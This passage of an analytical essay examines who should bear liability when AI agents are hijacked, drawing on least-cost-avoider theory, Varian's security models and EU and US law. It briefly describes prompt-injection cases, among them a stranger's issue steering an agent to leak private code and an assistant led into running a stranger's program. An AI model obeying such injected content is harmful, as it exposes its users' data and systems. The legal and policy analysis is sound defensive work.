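(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 167

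Three versions of the summary bring the total to about 500 engineers. A weakness of this design is that the engineers only propose repairs. Unlike Microsoft, they do not have to worry about breaking other companies' programs, so they might follow the summary more readily than a team that has to maintain the result.

A company with a busy bounty programme could run a more realistic trial. For a random half of incoming reports, it would hide the reporter's chosen category from the triager but leave the evidence intact. Six months later, it would record which layer its engineers had changed in response to each report. If categories influence repairs, reports with a visible category should lead to changes in the named layer more often than reports with a hidden one. Several companies would have to take part, since one company's teams and products might be unusual.

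Researchers could also study past reports, but they would need the refused ones as well as those that led to a CVE record. They would have to use descriptions written before the repair, so that the repair could not have influenced them. They would also have to compare flaws of similar severity whose makers controlled similar parts. Two people who did not know the repair could classify each description, and two others could identify the changed layer from the code. For a hosted service such as Copilot, only the company has that code, so the study would depend on makers recording and sharing what they changed.

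## Who can prevent the harm most cheaply and what the law requires

In 2007, Mozilla fixed Firefox while insisting that Internet Explorer was at fault. A court could have ordered the same fix without deciding which browser was at fault, because the party best placed to prevent a harm isn't necessarily the one that caused it.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi built a theory of accident law on this idea in 1970. In his theory, one aim of the law is to minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain that if bargaining cost nothing, the people involved would arrange for whoever could prevent the accident most cheaply to do so. In practice they can't; Dana, for example, could not have negotiated with the makers of every part on the laptop. Under the theory, courts should therefore make the party with the cheapest precaution pay for the accident,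 whether that is the injurer, the victim or somebody else. This "cheapest cost avoider", or least-cost avoider, then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm.

*Neologisms Revisited* (Calabresi, 2005) lists four ways to reduce these costs. The law can forbid the conduct, charge people who were at fault, charge the least-cost avoider, or charge whoever can most easily find the least-cost avoider. Which works best is an empirical question, but each option requires the lawmaker to know less than the one before. The last option suits AI agents because it is often unclear which repair would be cheapest. A harness's developer chooses the model and the software kits, so a developer who bore the loss could compare changing the harness with having a supplier make a change, and pay for the better one.

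### Varian's three kinds of security

The least-cost avoider is the right party to charge when one party acting alone can prevent the harm. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, shows what happens when security depends on several people. The economist compares three ways of defending a city. Everyone may add to one wall, the wall may be only as good as its lowest point, or there may be several walls of which only the highest matters. If two parties make efforts x₁ and x₂, the cases look like this, with an example from agents added to each:

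| Case | Security depends on | Example | Whom to charge after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | x₁ + x₂ | Model training and filters that each stop some injections | The party with the lowest cost of effort |
| Weakest link | The smaller of x₁ and x₂ | Privacy labels that a tool server attaches and a harness enforces | Any party that fell below a set standard of care |
| Best shot | The larger of x₁ and x₂ | Barriers on one attack path, any of which would stop the attack | As for total effort |

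Without liability, each party considers only its own losses. Suppose a break-in costs the maker of a software kit 1 unit and an application developer 10, while the same protection costs the maker 1 and the developer 5. The developer gets 2 units of benefit per unit spent and the maker gets 1, so the developer provides all the protection, although the maker could provide it at a fifth of the cost. There is also too little protection overall, because neither counts the other's loss. Varian proposes charging the maker for the developer's loss, so that the maker acts as if all 11 units were its own. The STDIO dispute fits this pattern, since Anthropic loses little when a stranger takes over somebody's copy of LangFlow.

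For weakest-link problems, Varian instead recommends a negligence rule, because if the harness's author had to pay for every leak, the server's maker could leave out the labels and still collect compensation. Under a negligence rule, a court sets a level of due care, and a party that falls below it pays for the other's loss. If one party meets the standard, the other does best by meeting it too. Such a rule could stop server makers and harness authors from waiting for each other to act on Microsoft's labels.

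Varian also considers an attacker whose effort cancels out the defender's. If effort costs the attacker less relative to its possible gain than it costs the defender relative to its possible loss, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacker keeps attacking. Someone who can email a thousand inboxes for almost nothing probably has this advantage. This favours barriers that work as well against the thousandth attempt as against the first, such as denying the agent a permission.

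### One stricter default or 32,000 guards

The way MCP's software kits start local programs looks like a best-shot problem, because a good check in the kit could protect products whose own checks are bad. About 32,000 code repositories depend on the kit. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each needs its own guard against outsiders' commands and that 5% get it wrong:

0.05 × 32,000 = 1,600

Those 1,600 projects stay exposed after 32,000 teams have done the work. One change by the kit's maintainers looks far cheaper.

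But a stricter default also creates work for legitimate users. Suppose the maintainers add the proposed "dangerous mode" switch for commands assembled while the application runs. Half of the 1,600 exposed projects accept outsiders' commands by accident, and the new default protects them. The other 800 accept these commands as a feature, so they turn the switch on and stay exposed. Another 3,200 projects assemble commands safely, and each spends a day turning on the switch and testing the result. That is 3,200 days of work to protect 800 projects, or four days per protected project.

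Schäfer and Schönenberger describe a test from the American judge Learned Hand that can tell us whether four days is too much. A party is negligent if it leaves out a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L:

B < P × L

A 1% chance of a break-in that would take 400 days of work to deal with is an expected loss of four days. The expected loss would easily be higher for a company that stores thousands of customers' data, but probably not for a hobby project. If 24,000 projects had to adapt instead of 3,200, the work of adapting would rise to 30 days per protected project. The argument for the switch depends on how many projects expose the launch by accident and how many use it safely, and both numbers are unknown.

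### When the duty moves to the deployer

The kit's maintainers also do not know how much harm a break-in would do in a particular installation. Only the deployer knows whether a token gives access to a folder of salaries or the code for a simple game.

In the GitHub MCP leak, a narrower token would have left one user with less help on private code, a smaller loss than if a compulsory filter had deprived every public project of outside bug reports. The user was therefore probably the least-cost avoider, provided the user knew that a stranger's issue could direct the agent.

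The deployer is the least-cost avoider when the danger depends on facts only the deployer has and the product gives the deployer an easy way to act on them. If the deployer lacks either the control or the warning, the least-cost avoider is the maker. Dana had no easy control, but the harness's author could have added a single confirmation prompt. The author is therefore the least-cost avoider in Dana's case, even if every part met its specification.

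### The EU's new product liability rules

European law comes close to this answer for some kinds of harm. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, which would have left products released that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones, but a correction in May 2026 fixed this. It may still be unclear which rules apply to an assistant released before the cutoff and updated every week.

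Software counts as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) describes a recital that treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A person who suffers harm must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid liability simply by showing that the product matched its own documentation.

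Courts judging a product must consider the "reasonably foreseeable effect" on it of other products that people can be expected to use with it. This provision matters most for agents. The developer of Dana's assistant built it to work with other makers' tools and could foresee that someone would install both a calendar and a program runner, so the developer cannot dismiss the combination just because another company made the tools. The program runner's maker might face the same argument if its product was meant for agents.

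Under the directive, liability falls mainly on the manufacturer of the finished product, who is also liable for a defective component, but only if the manufacturer added it or consented to its connection. A component can be a digital service that the product needs to function, which probably includes a language model reached over the internet. An assistant's author who lists a tool in its own marketplace has arguably consented, but the directive leaves it unclear whether an author consents to every server a user finds elsewhere.

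The maker of a component is also liable if the component was defective and made the product defective. The maker avoids liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product. Anthropic could use this defence in the STDIO dispute by arguing that LangFlow's settings page, not the software kit, let strangers run commands. The directive thus supports blaming whoever connects the parts, but leaves some room to blame the maker of a shared component.

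When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the whole amount from any of them. The company that pays can then seek a share from the others under national law. The injured person can therefore be paid before anyone divides the fault exactly, as the formulas for degrees of responsibility try to do. The stranger's part in the attack doesn't reduce the companies' liability, but Dana's own fault might, so an author could argue that turning off the prompts was careless. An author cannot rely on a contract that makes the customer responsible, because such clauses have no effect against the injured person.

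The directive also helps claimants prove their case. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to hand over relevant records, such as the harness's log. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the defendant may try to rebut this. Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. But the directive does not require a harness's author to keep a log.

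These rules cover only some of the losses that agents cause:

| Loss | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The stranger's program deletes Dana's private photos | Yes, if the product was defective |
| It deletes spreadsheets that Dana uses for work | No, because they are professional data |
| It ruins a laptop that Dana uses only for work | No, because it is professional property |
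| An agent publishes a developer's salary | Only if this leads to a listed harm, such as a medically recognised psychological injury |
| A stranger takes over a company's server | No, because only natural persons can claim for their own damage |

Most attacks that security firms have demonstrated on agents leak data or take over work computers, so many victims would have to rely on data protection law, contracts or ordinary negligence claims instead of the directive.

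### National delay and the withdrawn AI directive

EU countries have to pass national laws to put a directive into effect. By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an update from the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had shown no public progress.

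Germany's parliament has since scheduled a vote on its product liability bill for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the bill that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The German rules extend to apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's parliament, by contrast, had no government bill five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A person harmed in a country that is late generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company. They must use the old national law, which courts should interpret in line with the directive where they can.

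National versions of the directive may also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose easier conditions for presuming a defect than the directive's "excessive difficulties" test. The directive mostly forbids such differences, so courts there may have to reconcile the two. Finland also denies manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, while Germany generally allows it. That defence would be weak in claims over prompt injection, which manufacturers have known about for years.

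The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament disagreed about whether to revive it, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already provides enough rules. Recent incidents with agents raise a further problem, Jahangir (2026) points out in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, because some of them happened during testing, before anyone had sold a product.

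### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) aims to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. It sets security requirements for software and connected devices, and most of these requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on sale.

*Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, as reproduced by springlex, requires a manufacturer to report any actively exploited vulnerability in its product to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. That notification includes measures users can take, according to the vendor Sorena. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Severe security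 incidents have a similar procedure.

These deadlines replace voluntary disclosure practice only for flaws that attackers already use. Attackers were exploiting LiteLLM's test pages by June 2026, so a maker covered by the Act would have to report a comparable flaw discovered today within 24 hours. Mindgard's report to Cursor would not have triggered that deadline without evidence that someone had used the planted file against a customer. The duty also concerns a vulnerability "contained in the product", and each maker of Dana's tools could deny that its product contains one. A regulator might answer that the takeover was a severe incident affecting the assistant's security, but the Act does not specify which maker should report a danger that exists only when products are combined.

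From December 2027, Article 13 will also require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to tell whoever makes or maintains it. The manufacturer must also address the vulnerability in its own product and share the code for any fix it has written for the component. A company that considered MCP's software kit vulnerable, as LiteLLM's makers did, would therefore have to report the problem to the kit's maintainers. It would also have to protect its own customers, even if the maintainers replied that the behaviour was expected. The Act thus helps makers of shared components learn about vulnerabilities but leaves the firmest duty with whoever builds the finished product.

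National delay matters less here because the Act is a regulation, which applies without a national law. Germany's parliament first debated a bill to implement it in June 2026, according to *Umsetzung der EU-Cyberresilienz Verordnung* (Hausding, 2026). Late bills may delay enforcement, but they do not postpone the manufacturers' duties. The EU's legal database marks the Act as changed, but the current version still has the original publication date, which suggests the changes were corrections rather than new deadlines.

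### Supply chains under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire. Under Article 25, as adopted in 2024, a company becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A recruiter who turns a general assistant into a tool for scoring CVs could take on these duties. Suppliers of a high-risk system's tools and components must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs.

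This again assigns responsibility to whoever connects the parts, and it includes the cooperation between makers that agent systems usually lack. But it will not help soon. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An ordinary office assistant like Dana's would probably not be high-risk even then.

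Makers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, including telling companies that build on a model about its capabilities and limits. This does not make the model's maker liable when a stranger misleads the model, but it weakens any claim that an application author could not have known of the risk. The Commission is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over break-ins by agents, according to Stanciuc, so the view that the model is at fault may yet be tested under the Act.

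### The United States

Under California's AB 316, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Dana could therefore sue the model's maker and the harness's author, and neither could use the defence that the assistant had acted on its own. They could still blame each other, or Dana, and the statute does not support any of the four views over the others in that dispute.

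A federal court in Florida dealt more directly with component makers' liability in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide. The judge allowed product liability claims over the app's design to proceed, along with a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The case later settled, so the ruling shows only that such a claim can survive an early challenge. The case also concerned harm from conversation, not from a hijacked tool or misuse of a user's credentials.

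### Unpaid maintainers

The least-cost avoider will sometimes be a volunteer. Suppose one person maintains the calendar connector unpaid, thousands of products include it, and a day's work on its default settings would protect them all. Holding the volunteer liable for every break-in would achieve little, because they could not pay and would probably stop maintaining the connector.

The Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds the connector into a commercial product remains liable for that product, including the volunteer's part. The directive also lets a manufacturer agree not to seek repayment from a small company that supplied defective software. The Cyber Resilience Act also excludes unpaid maintainers, and places lighter duties on organisations that support open-source projects used commercially.

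MCP's own software kits are harder to classify under the directive. They are free, and a non-profit foundation now hosts the project, but companies with products to sell do much of the work on it. Supplying software free of charge can still be a commercial activity under the directive, so a court would have to decide whether the companies' involvement makes the supply of these kits commercial.

When volunteers maintain a component, both laws amount to Calabresi's fourth option. They put the burden on the company that can find the cheapest repair and let it pay for that repair in whichever component needs it. The company might send the maintainer a finished patch, as the Act will sometimes require, or pay for the day's work. Neither law requires it to pay, and when thousands of companies rely on the same connector, each has a reason to wait for another to pay.
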